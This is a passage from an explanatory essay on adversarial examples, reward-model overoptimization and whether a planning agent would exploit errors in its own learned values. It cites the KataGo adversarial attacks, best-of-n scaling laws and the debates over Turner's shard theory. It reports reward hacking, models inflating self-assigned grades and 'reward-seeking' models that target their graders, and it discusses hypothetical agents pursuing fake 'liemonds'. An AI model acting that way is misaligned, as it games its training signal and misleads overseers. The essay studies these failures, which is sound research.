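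On the spheres, the errors depend on how the network is trained. When the simple network saw fresh points throughout training, it got all 500 αs right. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and kept training, errors returned within about 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss, which can fall while the worst case gets worse. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that a different method, using a modest amount of data, produces a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack.

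Even the perfect version of the simple network would be bad to maximize. Its "outer sphere" score keeps growing as a point moves away from the centre, so the highest-scoring points are far outside both spheres. The point that scores highest as "inner sphere" is the centre, which is on neither sphere. Training only required the network to separate points on the two spheres, not to score other points sensibly.

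### The most face-like face

The best-known argument over maximizing a concept is about faces. Yudkowsky had claimed that human value is fragile, so an AI that had learned all of it except boredom might fill the future with repeats of one excellent moment. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators hardly ever leave out noses. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to forget a whole part, and Grace doubted that slight errors in values would be disastrous. She thought an AI that learned her values as well as generators had learned faces might well carry them out better than she did.

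Nate Soares was not persuaded. He said he would take notice when the image that a system judged most face-like looked human.

Others objected that nobody makes faces this way. A generator turns random numbers into an image and is trained to produce each kind of face about as often as real photographs do, so it samples from a distribution. One participant pointed out that if the random numbers are all set to zero, their most probable value, the generator produces an ordinary face. Soares's defenders replied that an agent trying to achieve something has to produce better than typical results. They said that a writer who wants an excellent essay wants the one that ranks highest by the writer's own measure of quality, not the most probable one.

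The typical outcome, the most probable outcome and the highest-scoring outcome can be very different, as a biased coin shows. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 tosses will usually contain about 60 heads. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, which almost never happens. If the score is the number of switches between heads and tails, the highest-scoring sequences alternate on every toss, whatever the coin's bias.

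Developers can also combine sampling with a score, which they call guidance. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the generator produces image *x*, guided generation aims for

*p*<sub>λ</sub>(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(λ*s*(*x*))

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. At λ = 0 this is plain sampling, and as λ grows the score matters more. Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from a random pattern in many steps, can approximate this by also moving a little up the slope of the score at each step.

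Suppose ordinary faces score 5, and one image in a million from the generator is a freak that scores 15. About 2 per cent of the guided images are freaks at λ = 1, and 99.8 per cent are at λ = 2. Unlike a quantilizer, guidance puts no cap on how much likelier the freak can become.

One participant said this happens in planners built from diffusion models, where stronger guidance produces plans that score higher but look less realistic. Weak guidance avoids the problem by keeping outputs close to the generator's training data. This works well for portraits but, like quantilizing, is a handicap when a task requires a plan unlike those in the data.

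Grace's faces are good evidence that learning from examples doesn't drop important parts of a concept, but weak evidence about the highest-scoring image, because they didn't come from a search for it. Some face generators are trained to fool a discriminator, a network that judges whether an image is real. One participant predicted that the image the discriminator scored highest would look thoroughly inhuman, but had not tested this. They also expected that if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, the generator would start to produce such images. An agent that keeps improving its plans against a value function that no longer gets corrections would be in the same position as that generator.

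### Training on the attacks

Developers can make a classifier more robust by attacking it during training. Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that solve

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where *L* is the network's error on the altered image. The inner search finds the most damaging change within the limit, and training then adjusts the network to classify that image correctly too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this for handwritten digits. Attackers then needed much larger changes to fool the network, and many of these changes made sense to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

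In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such changes would also fool people. They generated changes of up to size 30 using classifiers trained to withstand changes of size 3. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second, then chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

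With changes of size 30, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the change was meant to suggest a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Random changes of the same size and those designed with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect.

When a search raises the "dog" score of a robustly trained classifier, the picture tends to look more like a dog to people too. This is encouraging for learning concepts that can withstand optimization. But the optimization stayed fairly close to its starting picture and was not a search for the highest-scoring picture possible. When it started from pure noise, people still chose the intended animal 70 per cent of the time, though for some animals the pictures were often unconvincing. People also needed changes about twice as large as the network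 did, so the two still disagreed about many pictures. Even when they agree, both can be wrong about the animal photographed, as when someone alters a photograph of a cat until both call it a dog.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, the rules settle who has won, so human perception doesn't matter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo chooses moves with a value network and a tree search. They trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internals. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

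The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically gives KataGo a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

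More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. It won 97 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won 82 per cent at a million simulations and 72 per cent at 10 million, although Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of these two settings. A deeper search can reach the capture itself, which corrects the value network's mistake. Searching further ahead wouldn't help the diamond agent, because its only mistake is the score it gives the glass room.

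After the attack became known, KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even at 65,536 simulations per move. Another got KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly, and won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations.

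Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds almost every time. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 simulations. It used another kind of ring, which a person could easily have handled. Switching KataGo to a different network architecture did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained that way only faces opponents that choose moves the way it does.

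### What attackers show about planners

The Go attacks are strong evidence that a learned value function can contain large overestimates even when the system plays far better than any human. They also show that fixing the known errors can leave many similar ones.

The attacks on KataGo are weaker evidence that an agent's own planner would find errors in its learned values. The attackers were trained to make KataGo lose, and they chose half the moves in every game. KataGo's own search had rarely reached these positions during self-play; otherwise, training would probably have corrected its estimates. Errors that survive training tend to be ones the planner seldom reached, and it may keep missing them unless its search or circumstances change.

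A planner also works under different limits from someone attacking an image classifier. It can't set each pixel directly, because it has to find actions that produce the input. But it doesn't have to stay close to an ordinary example, so it can consider inputs that most image attacks rule out.

An adversarial example isn't necessarily the highest-scoring input. Altering a photograph of a cat until a network classifies it as a bird shows that a bad input can get a high score, but a planner that maximizes the "bird" score would still choose a real bird if one scored higher. The argument about planners holds only if a bad input outscores every good one the planner considers, and most attacks don't test for that.

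### Whether enough training removes the errors

Christiano guessed in 2018 that adversarial training would remove Yudkowsky's "squiggles" if networks had enough capacity and data. In the reply that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes, he reasoned that a network needs more of both to correctly classify every variation of a natural image than to classify most of them. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

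The spheres result partly supports Christiano's view, because the simple network became perfect with unlimited data. Go is more discouraging. It has fixed rules, an opponent with few options at each turn and highly skilled programs, yet nine rounds of adversarial training were not enough to make play robust. However, Wang and colleagues found that attacks on a KataGo version with some adversarial training needed more computation for each gain in win rate. They think far more of this training might make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

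Zack Davis, who said he was not an expert, took the results of Gaziv and colleagues in 2024 as a clue that developers could remove the squiggles after all. He thought hidden features and high-dimensional geometry explained most adversarial examples, and that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could fix them.

Wei Dai replied that adversarial training doesn't carry over easily to a planner. The method needs a limit on what the attacker may do, and a planner that can reshape the world has no fixed limit. It also needs a correct label for every altered input. With photographs, trainers assume anything within ε of a picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird. No such rule holds for plans, where a small change can turn a good plan into a disaster. For example, the diamond agent's press might work at one pressure and explode at a slightly higher one. People could judge each new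 plan themselves, but Dai noted that this is slow and costly, and that human judgment may also have adversarial inputs.

Dai also suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. Classifiers tend to rely on fine texture where people rely on overall shape, and Dai took this as a sign that the two learn differently. Another participant replied that the difference shrinks as networks grow. One vision model with 22 billion parameters relied on shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people, though other changes by its developers may have contributed.

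*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) applies adversarial training to simple multiplayer games. In a cooperative game, an unrestricted adversary can always ruin the score by refusing to play properly, which doesn't expose its partner's weaknesses. The paper's method prevents this sabotage, and agents trained with it held up well against the attacks it still allows.

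An agent can also easily seem more robust than it is because nobody has tuned an attack to it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 versions of one attack against agents with six different defences, and the most damaging versions were mostly different for each agent. The diamond agent's planner would always search the agent's exact value function, so attacks developed on other agents could easily miss the plans it would find.

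## How the problem compares with overoptimizing a reward model

Developers of chatbots run into a similar problem when they optimize a language model against a reward model. Because the reward model is a separate network, researchers can freeze it, optimize against it as hard as they like and see how the quality of the answers changes. They have measured this problem much more precisely than anyone has measured a planner exploiting its own values, so it matters how alike the two problems are.

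### Measuring overoptimization

Such an experiment needs a measure of true quality, and paying people to judge every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Whichever of two answers it scored higher counted as the better one. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

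They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the model tends to write answers with high proxy scores.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence,

KL = E[log π(*y*) − log π₀(*y*)]

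where π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing answer *y*, π(*y*) is the probability after optimization, and the average is over answers from the optimized model. For best-of-*n* this comes to log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score, *R*, followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

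Here *a* reflects the early benefit of optimizing, and *b* reflects how fast that benefit wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

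The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero, which is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The gain there is *a*²/(4*b*). Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 (invented values).

| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

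Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 reduces the gain by only 0.09. The best-of-*n* gain disappears entirely at twice the *d* of its peak, whatever the values of *a* and *b*, but getting there can take an enormous number of samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1), and its gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

These smooth curves are averages over many questions. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a long-winded description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

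The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, and most people would disagree. The gold model is also a learned scorer, and the experiment can't detect answers that it scores too highly. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the gap between the labels and what people want.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. As proxy size increased, *b* fell smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed, so the smaller *b* moved the peak further from the starting model. In the example above, halving *b* would double the maximum gain, to 2.5, and move the peak from 1,400 samples to 200 billion.

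More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once left it unchanged.

A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is only weak evidence against the claim that better planners do worse, because a larger model that writes the same number of answers isn't searching harder. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy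 deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

The usual KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In these experiments, it made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues say this result may depend heavily on training settings. Stopping early helps only if one knows roughly where the gold score peaks.

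Another defence is to retrain the reward model on fresh human judgments as optimization proceeds. If *k* rounds each cover a distance *d*/*k*, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a total gain of

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a single run to *d* = 7.4 ends with no gain, whereas four rounds over the same distance gain about 5.1. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from their formula but did not test it. The benefit can't keep increasing with *k* indefinitely, because the formula fails at very short distances.

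### When more samples make answers worse

Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on comparisons between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the same formula had half the error of a quadratic one.

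Quality need not fall eventually, though. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as *n* grows, the average true quality of a best-of-*n* answer either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. To see why, rank all possible answers by proxy score from *u* = 0 to *u* = 1, and let *r*(*u*) be the true quality at each rank. Average quality is then

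∫ *r*(*u*) *n u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*

and a larger *n* moves the weight towards the top of the ranking. Suppose quality equals *u*, except that the top 5 per cent of answers are worthless. Average quality is 0.45 for a single random answer and peaks at 0.62 with four samples. From 14 samples on, it is worse than a random answer, and at 100 it is close to zero.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a method, HedgeTune, for finding the best *n*. It requires a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. In some of their tests, the proxy disagreed with true quality from the start, and the best policy was not to optimize at all. The diamond agent's trainers could measure the intended value of ordinary mining plans, but HedgeTune would also need that value for the top-ranked plans, which perhaps nobody has tried.

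Good average accuracy doesn't protect best-of-*n* either. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far its answers fall short of those of a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

*C*/*N* + ε√*N*

where *N* is the number of samples, ε is the proxy's typical error on the starting model's answers, and *C* is large if the starting model rarely writes good answers. More samples make a good answer more likely to turn up, which shrinks the first term, but they also turn up more answers that the proxy badly overrates. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best *N* is about 160 and the shortfall is roughly 0.19. An ideal method with the same proxy could get this down to about 0.03. Huang and colleagues constructed cases where best-of-*n* really does this badly, but they are worst cases.

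In their experiments, the outcome depended mostly on the reward model. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote 8,192 candidate answers to each grade-school problem in GSM8K, and each of four reward models picked the one it rated most likely to be right. The smallest reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with no selection. The two largest, with 3 and 7 billion, raised it by 12.1 and 13.1 per cent, so even a very large search was worthwhile with a good enough reward model.

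Huang and colleagues also propose a different penalty, based on the average squared change in probabilities. The probability of each answer becomes

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · max(0, (*r̂*(*y*) − λ)/β)

where *r̂* is the proxy score, β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty with the same β, a rare top-scoring answer can become about 22,000 times as likely. The new penalty thus provides a cap like the quantilizer's. With a well-chosen β, it turned the smallest reward model's 5.6 per cent loss into a gain of 0.9 per cent and gave about the same results as best-of-*n* with the two largest.

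In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize each answer according to how unfamiliar it is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error on a new answer indicates how unfamiliar that answer is, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's score. On GSM8K, accuracy under ordinary best-of-*n* peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and was 81.1 per cent at 512 samples.

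On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the accuracy of best-of-*n* fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Adding the penalty raised the final figure to 11.0 per cent, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer gave 22.1 per cent, so using the reward model's scores made the results worse overall on this benchmark.

How hard developers can usefully search also depends on how much preference data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider answers whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain can't exceed

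σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *pM* is 1,000, the ceiling stops rising at *K* = 7.6, which best-of-*n* reaches with about 5,400 samples. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 14 per cent.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly with √(log *M*), which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about equally well. In the theory, an ideal proxy gives the average score to any answer it has no information about, so searching too hard wastes effort but does no harm. Real networks give such answers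 other scores, some of which are too high.

A separate safety filter offers only limited protection. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that a large enough search can almost always return an unsafe answer even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer, best-of-*n* with 3,000 samples returns such an answer 95 per cent of the time. An independent check on the diamond agent has the same weakness. Even if bad plans pass the check only by coincidence, a planner that considers enough plans will find some that do.

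### Incentive and ability

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI considered which training schemes encourage a system to exploit a scorer's mistakes. It calls the system developers want to deploy the "main system" and any model that helps train or check it a "helper". The ratings below are FAR.AI's subjective judgments from 2023.

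| Scheme | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive to exploit helper | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

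A system trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model can have an incentive to fool that model without wanting anything. Training strengthens whatever gets a high score, and fooling the reward model is one way to get it. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, has the same problem because its judgments are also used as the training signal.

In amplification, a model trained to imitate people answers harder questions by passing parts of them to copies of itself. The model has a strong incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, but it also has a lot of information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread through the rest of the work. Auditing tools give no training signal, so a model has less incentive to exploit their flaws. But developers who change the training and retry after each failed audit are in effect optimizing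 against the audit.

FAR.AI did not rate an agent that plans with its own learned values, but its reasoning suggests that such an agent would rate high on both ability and incentive. The planner can query the exact value function as often as its search budget allows, and it selects plans by their scores. None of the five schemes FAR.AI rated is high on both.

### When the evaluator is the agent's own

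The diamond agent's planner resembles best-of-*n* sampling more than reinforcement learning. Both leave the weights unchanged and pick the highest-scoring candidate, so the finding that the benefit of selection can peak and then decline applies to the agent fairly directly. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, which makes an exploit recur. If a chatbot learns to pad its answers, it will pad thousands of them, and developers have a good chance of noticing before release. The diamond agent might choose the glass plan only once, when it first has a furnace, and the plan may be hard to undo by the time anyone notices.

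Better evaluators should help the agent too, if their training data cover the kinds of plans it will consider. Gao and colleagues drew their comparisons from the same kind of answers that the proxies later scored. A planner with new technology may consider plans unlike anything in its evaluator's training data, and more examples of ordinary mining wouldn't do much to correct the evaluator's score for glass.

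With a chatbot, the faulty score comes from a separate network. The language model may contain enough information to identify a sponge as a better answer than a tornado, and developers can try to use that information. The diamond agent's world model also makes the right prediction about the glass room, but that doesn't change the room's score. The models that learned to pass their own inspection showed that putting the evaluator inside the system doesn't by itself protect against this problem.

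Neither plain tree search nor reinforcement learning distinguishes a high score from what the score is supposed to measure. An agent that could reason about its own evaluator might make that distinction. It could then either distrust suspicious scores or deliberately seek them out. Experiments on reward models can't settle which it would do.

The problem is much easier to correct with a reward model. Developers can stop a training run, collect new judgments, retrain the reward model and start again from the original language model. Even so, FAR.AI doubts that people can always keep up. It cites the attack on the Go program KataGo, in which an attacker that started from random play was winning decisively after as little as 0.3 per cent of KataGo's training time, or 6 per cent against a hardened version. With a planner, the whole search can take place within a single decision. People can correct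 the value function before or after that decision, but during it they can only block the plan, provided they see it and recognize what is wrong with it.

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour is simple to apply to a language model, because the starting model gives an exact probability for every answer and so serves as the baseline. For a planner, designers have to supply the baseline. In an agent like MuZero, they could use the action network, which gives a probability for each action. But MuZero trains that network to match the choices its search makes, so if the search exploits an error, the network gradually comes to treat the exploit as familiar. Designers would therefore need to keep an earlier copy of the network as the baseline. Capping how much likelier any one choice can become should help with plans as it does with answers, but it should also hold back good plans that are unfamiliar.

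The number of candidates at which quality peaks in best-of-*n* will not carry over to a planner, because a planner can search far more efficiently. Suppose a plan has eight steps whose scores add up, and at each step the planner draws ten options from its action network and keeps the best. After 80 evaluations it has found the best of 100 million combinations, at a KL divergence of 11.2 from the action network's choices. Best-of-*n* would need about 200,000 complete plans to reach the same divergence, more than three times the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran. A language model can search in the same way if a verifier scores its partial solutions. The theorems of Wachi and colleagues do not cover this kind of search, because they assume that each candidate is an independent draw. A budget of a few thousand evaluations might therefore be safe for choosing among finished answers but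 far too large for a planner that builds its plans step by step.

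## Whether an agent would exploit errors in its own values

A plain tree search treats all high scores alike, but a more capable agent might know that its judgment is fallible and take that into account when planning. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Alex Turner argues that an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for plans that score highly without producing diamonds, and good reason to avoid them. If he is right, an agent's values can contain many errors without leading to disaster.

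### Values that steer the search

Turner uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions built up by past reinforcement, which he also calls a shard. In his example, someone who values candy has several small dispositions. One makes them grab any candy they see. Another makes getting candy a goal when they are hungry and a half-formed plan would put some within reach. A third makes them salivate at the word "candy". They would still value candy if they stopped salivating, or if they had to be a little hungrier before they went looking. Likewise, two pupils will probably both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning.

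In this account, each disposition makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but nothing gives every possible future a candy score. Turner therefore calls "maximizing" such a value a type error, because there is no number to maximize. He accepts that a search for whatever most strongly activated the candy dispositions would probably find some bizarre input instead of a lot of candy. But a person who wants candy doesn't run that search, because it wouldn't get them any candy.

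Values also affect what an agent thinks about next. Turner tells a story about a schoolboy who has just started wanting to work hard. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite outside school, he predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in his mathematics class, so he makes an excuse and walks away.

The diamond agent could choose its search methods in the same way. Suppose it has an hour to think, and it could either work out how to improve its press or simulate a crowd of superintelligent minds and adopt whichever plan they argue for most persuasively. Its world model predicts that the simulated minds would talk it into a plan that yields few diamonds, so it works on the press. It has rejected a search method without looking at any of the plans it would have produced.

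Turner concludes that a reflective agent, one that can predict and direct its own thinking, would avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse but still misjudge some plans. For example, Turner might pass over the best of three research projects because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect a mistake like that to kill him. He thinks the danger comes from searching for plans in a way that selects for the largest errors.

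### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high score

Turner contrasts this agent with a grader-optimizer, which aims to have its plans evaluated highly. He imagines a mother who can choose what her idle son will care about. If she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, he will favour the plan that would impress her most, and if he is clever, he will find impressive plans that involve no work. To prevent this, she would have to judge correctly every plan he could think of. If she makes him care about working hard, he has no reason to choose a plan that only looks like work, so she doesn't have to judge every plan correctly.

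Someone can grade plans without being a grader-optimizer. In one of Turner's examples, Bill finds his workshop windows smashed and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, but spends a few more seconds considering other ideas because he has lost diamonds by rushing before. In another example, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to find better ways of deluding himself. Bill compares plans in both examples, but he is a grader-optimizer only in the second.

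Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, thought Turner's essays conflated two designs. In one, part of the agent lists plans and another part grades them. In the other, the agent's world model also includes a representation of the grader, and the agent's best plans are ones in which that grader gives a high score.

| | Contains a grader | Also models the grader and aims at its output |
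|---|---|---|
| Aim of its plans | Diamonds, as it understands them | A high score from its own grader |
| Human comparison | Someone who does what feels like a good idea | A hedonist who plans to have that feeling |
| Would it tamper with its grader? | No, since tampering makes no diamonds | Yes, if it could |
| Would it make glass that it counts as diamond? | Yes, if it thought of it | Yes, unless tampering scored higher |

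Byrnes thinks people contain a grader, which is the feeling that something is a good idea. He considers this nearly a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. Most people don't go further and aim at the feeling itself.

Turner replied that he didn't object to an AI that contains a grader. His warning covers only an agent that also models the grader and aims at its output. His argument gives reason to doubt that an agent that merely contains a grader, such as a diamond agent built like MuZero, would plot to fool itself, but it doesn't address the bottom row of the table.

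Training might also turn an agent that merely contains a grader into one that aims at the grader's output. Byrnes sees obvious reasons this could happen in powerful reinforcement learning with a world model, though he doesn't think it inevitable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that learns to represent the process grading it and then targets that process's judgments. It cites findings that partly trained versions of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting. The grader in those cases was the outside process that scored the model's outputs. A model can think about a grader without caring about the grade, but thinking about the grader is one ingredient of an agent that aims at its output.

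*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a model that writes an answer and grades it between 0 and 1, with the grade serving as its reward. If the model would honestly grade a decent answer 0.7, it can get more reward by writing nonsense and grading it 1. The experiments found inflated grades, as this reasoning predicts. But this training rewards the model directly for the grade, whereas Turner proposes to reward an agent for reaching diamonds.

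Training a system heavily on a score doesn't necessarily make it pursue that score. One participant in the LessWrong debate gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was heavily trained to predict text accurately but wouldn't choose the most predictable text if asked to pick its own training data.

### Liemonds

In 2023 two LessWrong users argued at length about the case in the bottom row of the table. One of them, who had described the tree search with no malicious part, coined the term "liemond" for an object, such as the diamond agent's cut glass, that fits the agent's concept of diamond without being one and is far easier to make in bulk than a diamond.

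The more pessimistic user imagined a reflective agent choosing whether to simulate other superintelligences, research ways to make diamonds, or research ways to make liemonds. It rules out the simulation because the simulated minds might hack it. It then chooses to research liemonds because it could make vastly more of them than diamonds. This choice is not a mistake by the agent's own values, so it doesn't trigger the kind of caution Turner describes.

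The optimist agreed that the agent would happily accept a liemond if it came across one, but saw no reason why it would go looking. Training had rewarded it around diamonds, and so had strengthened habits that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology. Making liemonds takes different steps, which training never rewarded, and the agent won't make them by accident while trying to make diamonds. The optimist also expected the process to correct itself. An agent that keeps finding real diamonds gets better at finding them, and its concept becomes more firmly tied to them. (The optimist did not claim that anyone knows how to train such an agent.)

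They also disagreed about what a planner is for. The optimist saw it as a general tool that the agent applies to whatever goal it has in mind, such as finding a route to a bar. On this view, the agent could give it the goal "maximize my value function", but that would be an odd choice.

The pessimist thought an intelligent agent would come up with liemonds anyway. Someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer could one day run their minds. Nothing in human evolution rewarded that idea, and it is a bizarre loophole if the standard is passing on genes, because uploaded people have none. People still thought of it, and its supporters consider it a good way to save lives.

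How much protection habits give depends on how long the agent searches. Turner sketched a reflective planner in what he calls preliminary code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five modifications at a time, and adopts one if the agent's diamond shard scores the result above the current plan. It repeats this until it can find no further improvement. (Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has disputed whether this code differs from a grader-optimizer.)

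Suppose the press plan scores 27 and the glass plan 90, as before, and one suggestion in 1,000 leads to glass. After ten rounds, or 50 suggestions, the chance that glass has come up is about 5 per cent. After 1,000 rounds it is over 99 per cent. Once the planner adopts the glass plan, it won't go back to the press, because the press scores lower. An agent that settles for the press after a few rounds will usually be fine, but this habit only delays the glass plan, and the agent would still adopt it if it came up.

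The optimist had a good analogy for why a delay might be enough. If you sampled 10,000 pictures from a face generator and kept the five that a flawed face classifier scored highest, the optimist was willing to bet that all five would be faces, because such a generator hardly ever produces anything else. The pessimist replied that picking the best of 10,000 applies only 13 or 14 bits of selection, one for each time the field is halved. This is safe as long as fooling the classifier takes more bits than that. A planner that builds its plans step by step could pass that limit much sooner than the number of plans it evaluates would suggest.

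Another case is an agent that acts from a trained policy and has a critic only to help train it. The optimist argued that if the agent never came near a liemond during training, the critic's high rating of liemonds never affected the policy. CoinRun gives this view some support, since the critic there rated the end wall highly but the policy ran straight through it. The pessimist replied that the policy still learns much of what the critic rates highly. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training will strengthen whatever leads the agent to blue ones. If such an agent later found a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting its diamonds.

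On some designs they agreed. Suppose an agent picks each possible future *h* with a probability proportional to

exp(*U*(*h*)/*T*)

where *U* is its learned score and *T* is a small number. At *T* = 10, the diamond agent would be about 540 times as likely to cut glass as to run the press. Both users thought the scores in this design would have to withstand a search for their errors. The optimist also accepted that a tree search that takes the action with the highest expected value is optimizing for its value function, but expected competent agents to plan in other ways. On that point the evidence from MuZero favours the pessimist, at least for board games, where tree search has worked very well.

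### Mistakes the agent could recognize

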